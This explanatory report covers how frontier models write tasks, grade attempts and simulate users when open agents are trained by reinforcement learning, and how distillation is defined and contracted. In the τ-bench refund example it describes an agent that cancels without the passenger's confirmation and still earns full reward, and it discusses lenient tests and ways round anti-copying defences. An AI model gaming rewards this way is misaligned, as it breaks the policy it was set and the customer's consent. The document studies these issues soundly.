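# Frontier models as task generators, graders and user simulators for training open agents

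## How an agent is trained, and where a frontier model can help

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a database search, read the result, and choose what to do next. Developers train a model to do this late in its training, after it has learned language from a large amount of text. They need tasks for the model to attempt, a way to score its attempts and, if the agent will deal with people, someone for it to talk to.

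An open developer is a company, laboratory or research group that trains models and releases their weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour). It can get all of this from a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. The frontier models discussed here are closed, meaning that the owner keeps the weights and sells access through an interface, or API. The simplest use of this access is trajectory cloning, in which the developer records the frontier model doing a task step by step and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the record. In the hybrid route, the student learns from its own attempts by reinforcement learning, and the frontier model only writes the tasks, grades the attempts or plays the user. People disagree about how much capability passes to the student along the hybrid route and whether defences against copying can stop it, and both questions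 depend on what exactly the student trains on.

### An airline refund

An environment is the software world in which an agent acts: its tools, its files or database, a starting state, and a way to check success. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. The environment has a state that the agent cannot see directly. Each action may change that state and returns an observation and a reward. The agent knows only the history of its actions and observations, and its policy maps this history to a probability for every possible next action. In a language-model agent, the network is the policy and its actions are mostly text.

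*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) includes an environment of this kind for an airline's customer service. It has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has thirteen tools, six of which can change the records. The agent also gets a written policy with strict refund rules. It may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking or if the airline has cancelled the flight, and a business-class reservation at any time. Otherwise, an economy passenger needs travel insurance and a reason it covers, meaning health or weather. Loyalty status does not affect these rules. The cancellation tool does not check any of these conditions, so the agent has to. Before changing a booking, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes.

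Suppose a passenger booked an economy seat five days ago, bought insurance, and now has the flu. She asks to cancel and get a refund, but mentions the insurance and the flu only if the agent asks. The right decision is to cancel and refund her, but to reach it properly the agent must find the insurance in the database and ask her why she is cancelling.

A τ-bench task combines this starting situation with two things the agent never sees: a brief that specifies who the passenger is and what she wants, and the database changes a correct agent would make. Yao and colleagues wrote the briefs by hand, ran trials with GPT-4 Turbo as the agent, and reworded each brief until it allowed only one correct final state of the database.

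A rollout is one complete attempt by the student, here the whole conversation from the passenger's first message to her last, including every tool call. The reward is the attempt's score. For the refund, code compares the final database with the correct one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. (Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular fact, such as a price, and the code searches its messages for it.) This is a verifiable reward, meaning a program computes it without any model's judgement. Yao and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can break the policy and still receive a 1, for example by cancelling the booking without asking the passenger to confirm.

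τ-bench began as a test for finished agents. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, turned it into a training ground, where open Qwen3 models practised on its 50 airline and 115 retail tasks. They kept the database comparison and dropped the search for required facts, because they found that it got in the way of learning to use the tools correctly.

### What the student writes and what it only reads

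To the student, a rollout is one long string of tokens in which the text it writes alternates with text it reads from other sources. The refund rollout goes roughly like this. The student reads the policy and the passenger's request, then writes a call to look up the reservation. It reads the record, which shows an economy fare with insurance, and writes a question about her reason for cancelling. It reads that she has the flu and writes out the details of the cancellation. It reads her yes and writes the call that cancels the booking.

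Training should act only on the tokens the student wrote. A mask $m_t$ marks these tokens, with a value of 1 for each token the student produced and 0 for each token it read. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on agents that query databases, explains that without the mask, the student would be trained to predict the rows the database returns and rewarded for memorising them. *Selective Rollout* (2026) adds that without a mask, unexpected text from the environment makes the training signal spike and destabilises the run.

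Tokens with label 0 are never training targets, but they stay in the student's context and affect its later actions. The student can therefore learn to respond well to a sentence without learning to write it.

### Trajectory cloning

In trajectory cloning the string of tokens comes from a teacher, the model that demonstrates the task. The developer puts a frontier model in the agent's seat at the refund desk, saves the conversation, and adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

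$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the recording, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student gives to that token after reading everything before it. Suppose the teacher asked the passenger why she wants to cancel, as the policy requires. A token of that question adds about 4.6 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if training raises the probability to 0.9. The sum covers every token the teacher wrote, so the loss is lowest when the student, given the same conversation, would write exactly what the teacher wrote.

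In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this for an agent that chooses and runs statistical tests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher. They collected 4,611 trajectories and discarded those that disagreed with a known answer, which left 3,851. The tool outputs stayed in the text with label 0. Other papers use finer weighting. *EviScene* (2026), on agents that check whether images are truthful, describes a weight of 2 on tool calls and the final report and 1 on reasoning. Its teacher was an open model, but the weighting is calculated the same way for any teacher. In *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), GPT-5.5 demonstrated a multi-step image-generation task. Only selected actions count towards the loss, and the teacher's failed attempts remain as context so the student can see what went wrong.

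### Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the student no longer learns from a recording. It tries the refund task itself several times, and the update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each attempt by comparing it with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. That network is often about as large as the student, and GRPO doesn't need it because it uses the group average instead.

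For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, each rollout gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The change in the weights is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens that the student wrote in rollout $i$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ stands for the direction in which to move the weights so that a token becomes more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

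Suppose the student attempts the refund four times.

| What the student did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Found the insurance, asked the reason, got a yes, cancelled | 1 | +1 |
| Saw an economy ticket older than a day and refused | 0 | −1 |
| Passed the passenger to a human colleague | 0 | −1 |
| Cancelled at once, without asking for a reason or a yes | 1 | +1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A rollout with reward 1 therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1, and one with reward 0 gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead, which changes only the scale.) The same advantage applies to every token the student wrote in a rollout, so if the refusal began with a good greeting, the greeting becomes less likely too. The hasty cancellation gets the same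 advantage as the careful one because the database check gives both the same reward.

The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* includes two terms that restrain how far the model changes, which the formula above leaves out. The first is a clip, which matters when the developer makes several updates from the same batch of rollouts. It removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once that probability has moved by more than a set fraction. Miao and colleagues, who use a variant of GRPO, set that fraction at 28 per cent upwards and 20 per cent downwards. On the first update no probability has moved yet, so the simple formula holds. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference version of the model. Many implementations drop it, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

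Because advantages are normalised within the group, they are all zero when every rollout earns the same reward, and the student learns nothing from the task. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this problem, which is common when tasks are too hard. A student that succeeds once in twenty tries will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about two times in three. The student also learns nothing from a task it always solves. When only some attempts succeed, rarer successes get larger advantages. For example, rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 give the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The tasks therefore have to match the student's ability and change as it improves.

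Han and colleagues also show that the two methods share one formula. If the teacher's tokens replace the student's and the advantage is fixed at 1, the GRPO update becomes, apart from scaling, a gradient descent step on the cloning loss. The methods differ in who wrote the tokens and how much credit they get. Cloning gives full positive credit to every teacher token, including any mistakes the developer hasn't filtered out, while reinforcement learning trains on the student's own tokens and can give them negative credit.

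### Where the frontier model enters

That shared formula has four inputs: the tokens to train on, the task, the credit, and the text the student reads while attempting the task. A frontier model can supply any of them. In the refund example, it does so by demonstrating the task, writing it, grading the attempt, or playing the passenger.

| Role | What the frontier model supplies | What the student trains to produce | What the student only reads |
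|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | A recorded conversation in which it was the agent | The frontier model's questions, tool calls and replies | The policy, the passenger's lines, the tool results |
| Task generator | The policy, the customer records, the passenger's brief, the code that checks the result | Its own questions, tool calls and replies | The policy, the passenger's lines and the records that its tools return, but never the brief or the code |
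| Grader | A score for the finished rollout | Its own questions, tool calls and replies | The policy, the passenger's lines, the tool results, and nothing that the grader wrote |
| User simulator | The passenger's side of the conversation | Its own questions, tool calls and replies | The frontier model's lines as the passenger, the policy, the tool results |

The demonstrator is the teacher of trajectory cloning, and it is the only one of the four whose words the student trains to reproduce.

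A task generator can do much of the manual work that Yao and colleagues describe. They designed the airline's rules and wrote its tasks themselves, but GPT-4 wrote most of the code that filled the database with plausible customers and orders. Miao and colleagues went further and produced 8,642 tasks by having a language model write both a statistical question and a program that simulates a dataset for it. The program runs the standard test on its own data, and the result becomes the answer key, so the reward stays verifiable even though a model wrote the task. For the refund desk, a frontier model could similarly invent a thousand passengers with different fares, insurance and reasons for wanting a refund, along with the correct final database for each.

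Graders matter most where code cannot detect the fault, as in the hasty cancellation. Yao and colleagues suggest that a language model could check whether the agent followed particular rules. Suppose a frontier model scores each rollout against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria: half the marks for the right final database, a quarter for asking the reason, and a quarter for getting a yes. The careful cancellation earns 1, the refusal and the handover earn 0, and the hasty cancellation earns 0.5. These four scores are the frontier model's only influence on training here. Their mean is 0.375 and their standard deviation about 0.41, so the advantages become +1.51, −0.90, −0.90 and +0.30. The student is still encouraged to cancel without permission, but less than a third as strongly as under the database check.

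The passenger's replies must fit what the agent has just written, which a fixed script cannot manage, so τ-bench uses a language model to play her. The model sees the hidden brief and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o for this part in every rollout of the training run. With eight attempts per task, 165 tasks and 25 passes through the data, that comes to about 33,000 conversations if each pass covers every task once. They gave both the customer's lines and the tool results the label 0, so the student read GPT-4o's text but was not trained to write it.

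Real projects mix these roles. Miao and colleagues first cloned Claude's trajectories, then ran reinforcement learning on the model-written tasks, with rule-based rewards and no model as judge. Zhao and colleagues also began with cloning, on about 2,000 conversations in which language models played the agent, the user and sometimes the tools, and then used GPT-4o as the customer. Measuring what the supporting roles contribute requires separating their effect from that of the earlier cloning. People also disagree about where to draw the line between helping and copying.

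### Two claims about the hybrid route

One claim is that a frontier model passes on more of its ability by writing tasks, grading or playing the user for a student's own attempts than by producing trajectories for the student to copy. The reasoning is that copying gives every teacher token equal weight and trains the student to match the teacher, whereas reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, including solutions the teacher would not have found. A fair test would start from the same student and give both methods comparable access to the frontier model.

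The other claim, which follows from the masks, is that output-based countermeasures have no effect if the student's loss never runs over the frontier model's words. These countermeasures change, mark or withhold a model's text so that training on it works worse or leaves a detectable trace. The claim is that they can't do this when the frontier model supplies only grades, which are numbers, tests, which are code, and the passenger's lines, which carry the label 0. The claim does not extend to traffic-based countermeasures, which rely on who sends requests and in what pattern, whatever the answers contain.

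Neither claim is settled. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers disagree over whether copying or reinforcement learning produces the better student, and that studies of defences take no measurements after the copying ends.

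## What counts as distillation: the line between copying a model and using it as a helper

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. In 2006 Rich Caruana's team trained a small classifier on a larger model's labels for a dataset, and it kept much of the larger model's knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers introduced the terms teacher and student in 2015. In 2019 Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster and reached 97 per cent of the original's performance, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026). In all of this work the student learned to give the teacher's answers. Companies and researchers disagree about whether distillation also includes training in which the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher only sets or grades the tasks.

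### A narrow and a broad meaning

In the narrow sense, distillation means training the student to reproduce the teacher's text or its probabilities. To copy probabilities, the developer needs to know how likely the teacher thought every possible next token $v$ was, written $p_T(v \mid y_{<t})$, and makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid y_{<t}) \,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid y_{<t})$$

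Suppose the teacher, at the refund desk, assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Why", 0.2 to "May" and 0.1 to "Could" as the first word of its next message. The loss is lowest when the student assigns the same probabilities. A developer who receives only text sees the word the teacher produced, but not the probabilities. If we assign that word a probability of 1 and all others 0, the formula becomes the loss for trajectory cloning.

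A practical test is what the student would do if training succeeded completely. After perfect cloning, it would write what the frontier model writes. After perfect reinforcement learning on the refund task, it could reach the correct database state through any conversation that leads there, without handling the passenger as the frontier model would. The hybrid route therefore falls outside the narrow meaning of distillation.

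In the broad sense, distillation is training a student on anything the teacher produced, whether that is text to copy, a task, a score or a line the student only reads. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described it as prompting a model for outputs that can be used to train another. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives a similar description. The hybrid route fits this meaning because the rubric grader's verdicts affect the student's weights. In the refund example, the grader lowered the advantage of the hasty cancellation from +1 to +0.30.

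Even the broad meaning has an outer edge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used Anthropic's Claude models to write its training pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. That kind of help affects the result, but the student doesn't learn from the script that trains it. (SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic, and those did go into the training data.)

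### Hard cases

Suppose a developer has the student attempt each refund eight times, asks a frontier model to pick the best attempt, and trains the student on that attempt with the ordinary cloning loss. This is distillation only in the broad sense, because the student wrote the tokens, even though the training is supervised and every token gets full credit. The frontier model's choice among eight attempts carries at most 3 bits of information ($\log_2 8$), whereas a demonstration would have supplied hundreds of tokens. The classification changes if the frontier model also edits the chosen attempt, because a student that trains on sentences the frontier model rewrote is copying that model. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had Claude clean and normalise reasoning transcripts as well as judge outputs.

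A frontier model that writes the reference answer is harder to classify. Let $a$ be that answer to a question $x$, and let the reward be 1 when the student's final answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The student's expected reward is then $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$, the probability that it ends with $a$. Cloning only the final answer would mean minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$. Both objectives are optimal when this probability is 1, so reinforcement learning has the same goal as copying for the answer itself, although the student still develops its own steps for reaching it.

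How much this matters depends on how much of the output the reference fixes. If the reference is only a decision to refund or refuse, almost all of the conversation is left open. Rewarding word overlap with a 300-word model reply fixes nearly everything, so it is in effect a slower way of cloning. The reference also passes on the teacher's errors. If the frontier model wrongly writes that loyalty members may always cancel, the student will learn to cancel for them. Computing the answer with a program, as Miao and colleagues did, avoids this.

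A written critique usually enters through the student's prompt. For example, if the student cancels too early, the frontier model writes that it should have listed the details and waited for confirmation. The developer adds this comment to the prompt and trains on the student's second attempt. The comment has the label 0, so the student isn't trained directly on its words. But if the comment contains a finished reply, the student can repeat it word for word, and the repeated words get the label 1. The developer may also delete the comment before training, so that the student learns to give the improved reply without the advice. This trains the content of the advice into the weights, and the mask can't prevent it because the advice is no longer in the text. One could measure how much of the comment's wording reappears in the training text, but any threshold for calling it copying would be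 arbitrary.

A developer who trains a local reward model needs the frontier model only at the start. The frontier model might compare 10,000 pairs of attempts, after which the developer trains a small model to predict its verdicts and uses that small model to grade millions of rollouts. The small model is a distilled model in the oldest sense of the word, because it learned from a larger model's labels, as Caruana's classifier did. The agent it grades is not a distilled model, because nothing in the agent's training rewards resemblance to the frontier model.

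Some reward models do reward resemblance, though. Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* describes a replication of generative adversarial distillation, a method by Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher and the small open model Qwen3-4B as the student. A reward model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's responses from the student's and keeps learning as the student improves. The student earns most when the discriminator can't tell the difference. These updates run over the student's own words, so a check of the mask would find no copying, yet complete success would be complete imitation. The narrow meaning therefore has to depend on the goal of training and not just on whose tokens are in the loss. (In this method "adversarial" refers to two networks that train against each other. The companies use "adversarial distillation" for distillation that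 the provider has not authorised.)

Simulated users are a simpler case as long as the loss mask covers their lines, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. Without the mask, their student would have trained to write GPT-4o's part, which is narrow distillation, although it would mostly have learned to write like a customer with a problem. Publishing the stored transcripts is a separate concern, because other people can then train on GPT-4o's text without a mask.

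The last case is a student trained on frontier-written text during pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns language from a large body of text. The loss in pretraining normally runs over every token, so such a student has copied the frontier model to some extent, even if all its later training is reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Developers sometimes do this on purpose. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim in the South China Morning Post that the company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its model Inkling with other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. It can also happen by accident, because the web contains unlabelled model-written text. "Distilled" therefore describes a stage of training better than a finished model, since a developer can truthfully say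 that its reinforcement learning involved no copying even if the model gained some of its ability from copying in pretraining.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one, and calls it a widely used and legitimate method. The company objected to what it described as large campaigns by three Chinese laboratories through fraudulent accounts. It listed rubric-based grading that made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning" among the aims of DeepSeek's accounts. It also wrote that such campaigns aim either to collect good responses for direct training or to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that reinforcement learning needs. By this account, a laboratory that uses Claude only to grade or to generate tasks can be carrying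 out a distillation attack, even if it never trains a model on Claude's answers.

Anthropic's September report describes the legitimate method more narrowly, as using a teacher's responses to train a student to mimic it. It reserves "illicit" for secret, industrial-scale operations that aim to rebuild one model's capabilities in another without the owner's permission. Scale, secrecy and lack of permission do not depend on the training method. Miao and colleagues were distilling in the narrow sense when they cloned Claude's trajectories, but they did it openly and not on an industrial scale. A hidden campaign that only asked for grades could meet the definition of illicit distillation if grades are enough to replicate a capability.

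The examples in the September report leave unclear how Anthropic classifies helper work. Its description of Xiaomi's "illicit distillation campaign" includes having Claude reconstruct developers' software environments from old transcripts, write both the developer's request and the model's response, and judge answers. But the report introduces Alibaba's use of Claude to develop reinforcement-learning environments with the words "Beyond distillation". Under the broad meaning, both companies' environment work would count as distillation if their student models trained on the results.

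Anthropic also gives no number for "industrial-scale", and the number of requests alone is a poor guide. If each of Zhao and colleagues' roughly 33,000 training conversations had five customer lines, GPT-4o received about 165,000 requests. Anthropic counted a little over 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek in February, but Zhao and colleagues' work was a small academic project that published its methods.

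OpenAI's definitions of distillation have become more explicit. In September 2026 it described adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another model, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That wording arguably covered grading already, since a grader's verdict is an output. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) dates to 20 November 2026, covers grading explicitly. It calls distillation a common technique in which one model learns from data that another produced, and gives answers, reasoning and judgements about "which answers are better and why" as examples. The examples do not include tasks or simulated users, but both are data that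 a model produced.

Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable distillation by whether it is authorised. The Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, accepts that its members distil their own models into smaller ones and sometimes authorise others to do so, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences. Whether a particular use is authorised depends largely on the terms the customer accepted.

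### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 applied to businesses and developers, including API users. Clause 3.3(e) barred customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. The agreement defined output as what the services return based on the customer's input. A score of 0.5, a refund task with its test code and a line spoken by a simulated passenger all fit that definition. The clause also uses the verb "develop", which is broader than "train on". On a plain reading, grading, task writing and user simulation were all forbidden when the resulting model competed with OpenAI, even if the student copied none of the words.

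One of the exceptions supports this reading. Customers could use output to develop models that mainly categorise, classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute them or make them commercially available to others. This exception makes most sense if OpenAI believed that its ban would otherwise reach models trained on labels. It might also allow a developer to keep a local reward model in-house, since sorting attempts into good and bad is a kind of classification. It is unclear whether the developer could then use that reward model to train a competing agent, which would benefit indirectly from the OpenAI model's verdicts. Publishing the reward model's weights would put it outside the exception.

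The agreement does not define "compete", which causes most of the uncertainty. An airline that trains an agent for its own refund desk hardly competes with OpenAI. A company that releases a general-purpose agent for anyone to download has a much weaker case that it is not competing. University researchers who train a small open model to study reinforcement learning fall in between, and could argue that a research model is not a rival product. A similar doubt applies to testing. A lab that asks a frontier model to grade its finished agent on a benchmark has not trained on the grades, but if it uses them to choose which version to release, OpenAI could argue that the output helped to develop the model.

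The agreement also gave customers ownership of all their output, so OpenAI's complaint against a competitor is that the competitor broke a promise about how it would use its own property. Toner likewise describes what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic complain of as a contractual violation. The promise has limited force. OpenAI could suspend the access of a customer who broke the restrictions, and that customer lost its protection against claims for indirect losses such as lost profits. But total damages were capped at what the customer had paid in the preceding twelve months, unless it had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which a company that hid its purpose might find hard to deny. A laboratory that buys logs of other people's conversations from a reseller has made no such promise about those conversations.

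OpenAI has since replaced that agreement with one that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, customers still own all their output under the new agreement. OpenAI's consumer terms of the same date forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI and forbid extracting output automatically. A developer who connected a training run to an ordinary ChatGPT account to play the passenger would break the extraction rule even if the student model did not compete with OpenAI.

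Toner reports that all three companies judged that the alleged Chinese campaigns breached their terms because the aim was to train competing models. The wording of such a ban matters for the hybrid route. A ban on using the *service* to build a competing model covers grading and simulation, whether or not a score counts as an output. If the terms only prohibit *training on outputs*, a developer can reply that it trained its student only on text the student wrote itself. The distinction makes little difference for laboratories in China, because Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude there or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so those laboratories would breach its restrictions whatever they used the model for.

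### Free-riding or ordinary practice

The providers' case rests on what their models cost to build. In a February 2026 letter to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling American models and, according to Frank Media's Russian explainer *Что такое дистилляция и почему ее боятся ИИ-гиганты*, compared such copying to riding without a ticket on American developers' investment. This argument applies even when no text is copied. A verdict on a refund conversation is useful only because the provider spent heavily on a model that can read the conversation correctly. Without that model, the developer would have to pay people to grade attempts, or write tasks by hand as Yao and colleagues did for τ-bench.

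Every customer benefits from the provider's investment. A bank that uses Claude to test its software pays a small fee for a model that was very expensive to build, and this isn't usually called free-riding. An open developer differs from the bank because it may later take customers away from the provider. The free-riding complaint is therefore strongest when the student is a real rival and owes much of its ability to the frontier model's help, and it weakens as either becomes less true.

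On the other side, researchers point out that distillation is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a researcher who works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry-standard technique and the use of closed APIs for it a grey area. According to the article, Ai2 distilled Olmo from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come largely from Chinese open-weight ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered that AI companies generally distil. OpenAI itself published instructions in October 2024 for distilling its leading models through its API, according to Techzine.

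These examples concern distillation as a whole, and using a model as a grader or task writer takes less of the provider's text than copying its answers does. Academic groups do it openly, as Yao and colleagues did with GPT-4 and Zhao and colleagues with GPT-4o. Although the practice is common, it can still breach a contract. Providers also have trouble telling legitimate users from competitors. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI watches for users who score responses or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A company that is only testing its own customer-service product may do both.

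Critics also accuse the providers of a double standard. *distilling the arguments down*, an article in a newsletter on AI and copyright, compares the providers' complaint with that of authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used their work without permission to build competing products. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that in September 2025 Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries. The authors relied on copyright, which binds everyone, while the providers rely mainly on terms that a customer accepted. Copyright would be of little help to a provider whose model had only graded attempts, since a bare score is hardly the kind of expression that copyright protects.

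The Frontier Model Forum adds a safety argument, that malicious actors could replicate a model's capabilities without its safety measures. This can apply to the hybrid route as much as to cloning. A student trained on a frontier model's grades to find software flaws would lack the provider's safeguards, but so would a student that learned the same skill without a frontier model. The argument therefore counts against the hybrid route only to the extent that the frontier model's help made the student more capable.

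## Frontier models as writers of tasks and environments

A frontier model that only writes tasks can finish its work before training starts. The tasks are useful only if they work and suit the student's ability, and the frontier model adds value only if a weaker model could not have written them just as well.

### From a website's name to a working environment

Li and colleagues distinguish pipelines that generate environments by extending an existing set of tasks, by building on real software or documents, and by starting almost from nothing. Agent World Model belongs to the last group, since its only human input is the names of 100 popular websites. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it with OpenAI's GPT-5 to generate 1,000 environments, each imitating an online service such as a shop, a pet-sitting marketplace or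 an insurance claims desk.

GPT-5 first invents services from a few examples. A classifier model keeps only those whose users create, read, change and delete records, which rules out news sites. The pipeline embeds each service's description and drops a new service if its cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85. It also limits the number of services in common categories such as online retail.

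GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each service, or 10,000 in all. An agent must be able to do each task with tools alone, without clicking through pages. Each task must also name specifics, such as a customer or a product number. The tasks come before the software because they act as its specification. If a task is to cancel an order, the database needs a table of orders with a column for their status.

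Next, GPT-5 designs the database and fills it with sample records that make every task possible. A refund task, for example, needs a booking that the passenger has not yet used. GPT-5 then specifies the tools and writes the code behind them. Wang and colleagues separated these two steps because asking for more than 30 tools at once often gave inconsistent results. The environments average 18.5 tables, 35 tools and almost 2,000 lines of code.

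Finally, for each task, GPT-5 writes a test function that compares the database before and after the rollout and lists the relevant changes. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 also acts as the grader. It reads the function's output together with the rollout and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. A badly formed tool call ends the rollout with a reward of −1.

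The pipeline runs each database, set of sample records and piece of tool code it generates. If one fails, GPT-5 gets a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. More than 85 per cent of these components worked on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues put the total cost at $57.09 per 100 samples, of which the tool specifications were the largest part at $23.74. If a sample is one environment, the whole collection cost about $570.

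### Checking the task and its tests

Code that runs can still set an impossible task or reward a wrong answer. The developer can rule out an impossible task by running a reference solution and confirming that it earns full marks. The developer can find tests that are too lenient by running wrong solutions and checking whether they fail.

Suppose the test for an airline refund only checks that the booking's status is now "cancelled". The reference solution passes, but so does an agent that cancels the booking without refunding the passenger, or one that also cancels all her other bookings. Running the test on either bad solution would reveal this fault, but running it on the reference solution would not.

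Agent World Model's automatic checks confirm only that the database accepts its records and that the tool server starts and lists its tools. A database can pass even if up to 10 per cent of its tables or records fail. Wang and colleagues rely on GPT-5's judgement during training to compensate for faults in the environments.

### What students gained from Agent World Model

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments, which held 3,315 tasks. In each training step the model attempted 64 tasks 16 times each, so 1,024 copies of the environments ran at once. They tested the trained models on three benchmarks that had not been used to generate the tasks. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, covers airline, retail and telecom customer service. MCP-Universe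 uses real online services.

The table gives scores in per cent. The middle row for each student comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. Here Wang and colleagues removed the GPT-5 grader and used the test code to set the reward.

| Student | Reward in training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No training | 54.9 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
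| | Test code only | 55.7 | 14.9 | 6.2 |
| | Test code and GPT-5 | 64.5 | 22.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | No training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| | Test code only | 60.0 | 29.6 | 5.6 |
| | Test code and GPT-5 | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | No training | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| | Test code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| | Test code and GPT-5 | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

With the full method, every student improved on every benchmark, by 9 to 12 points on BFCLv3 and by less on the others. The MCP-Universe percentages are consistent with a set of 179 tasks, so the 8B student's gain there amounts to solving 20 tasks instead of 12.

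When GPT-5 supplied only tasks, environments and tests, without acting as the grader, much of the gain disappeared. The 8B student still improved on two benchmarks, but the 4B student hardly changed and the 14B student got worse on τ²-bench. GPT-5 therefore seems to have helped more as a grader than as a task writer. That may be partly because its environments were faulty, since a grader that reads the whole rollout can take a tool crash into account when scoring the agent, which a strict test can't do.

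Wang and colleagues also trained the student to act on only its last few turns, as it would in use. This choice was unrelated to GPT-5 but mattered just as much. When they trained the 4B student on its full history instead, it scored 55.4 on BFCLv3, almost the same as with no training. Differences this large make it risky to compare gains across papers and credit them to the frontier model used.

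The students improved most on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8B student gained 26.7 points on tasks that need few tool calls and only 1.1 on the hardest. Training the 4B student on 10 environments severely damaged its performance, while training it on 100 brought large gains and 526 brought larger ones.

### Why difficulty has to match the student

Suppose a reward is either 1 or 0 and the student succeeds with probability $p$. The average reward is $p$. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the average of the squared reward is also $p$, so the variance is

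$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - \mathbb{E}[r]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variance measures how much the student's attempts at a task differ in reward. It is largest when the student's success rate $p$ is 0.5 and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so a task helps only when its group contains both a success and a failure. For a group of eight, this happens with probability $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$.

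| Success rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0196 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.0196 | 15% |

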